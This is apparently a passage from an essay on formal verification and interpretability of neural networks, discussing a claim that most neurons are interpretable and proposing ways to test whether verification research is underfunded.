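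Other researchers disagree about the prospects. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that people can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, had seemed too mixed up to interpret. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret, without more data or a larger model. If the hypothesis is right, compact proofs would have a much better starting point than Anthropic's change of plan suggests, though a description that convinces a person is still much weaker than a bound that holds for every input.

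### What would show underinvestment

Verification is underfunded only if additional effort on it would produce more valuable results than the same effort elsewhere, which can be tested. The field's small size isn't enough to show this, because a field can also be small when more work on it would achieve little, as with perpetual motion.

Computing time is the easiest thing to vary, so someone could repeat Konstantin Kaulen's timed-out runs with ten times the limit. If most of them finished, that would suggest short runs had been limiting progress. If few did, the money would be better spent on improving methods. Existing results suggest the latter, because tighter bounds helped far more than branching in Chiu and colleagues' comparison. But the networks there were small, and no one has shown that the gains continue on networks a thousand times larger.

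AI coding tools have also made extra labour cheap enough to experiment with. Vibecheck's second place in 2026 shows how quickly a newcomer can catch up using ideas that others have published. A better test of what extra labour can achieve would give many AI coding agents a year to improve a verifier on problems that no current tool can solve. The verifier would have to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which the competition doesn't yet require.

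Even if more effort solved more problems, the proofs would also have to be useful to justify it. A funder could ask an aircraft manufacturer or a grid operator to name a proof that would change what it is willing to deploy, then pay a team to attempt it. If such teams regularly succeeded and the organizations acted on the proofs, the present effort would be too small. A field of a few dozen people might be large enough if the teams failed or no organization could name a proof worth having.
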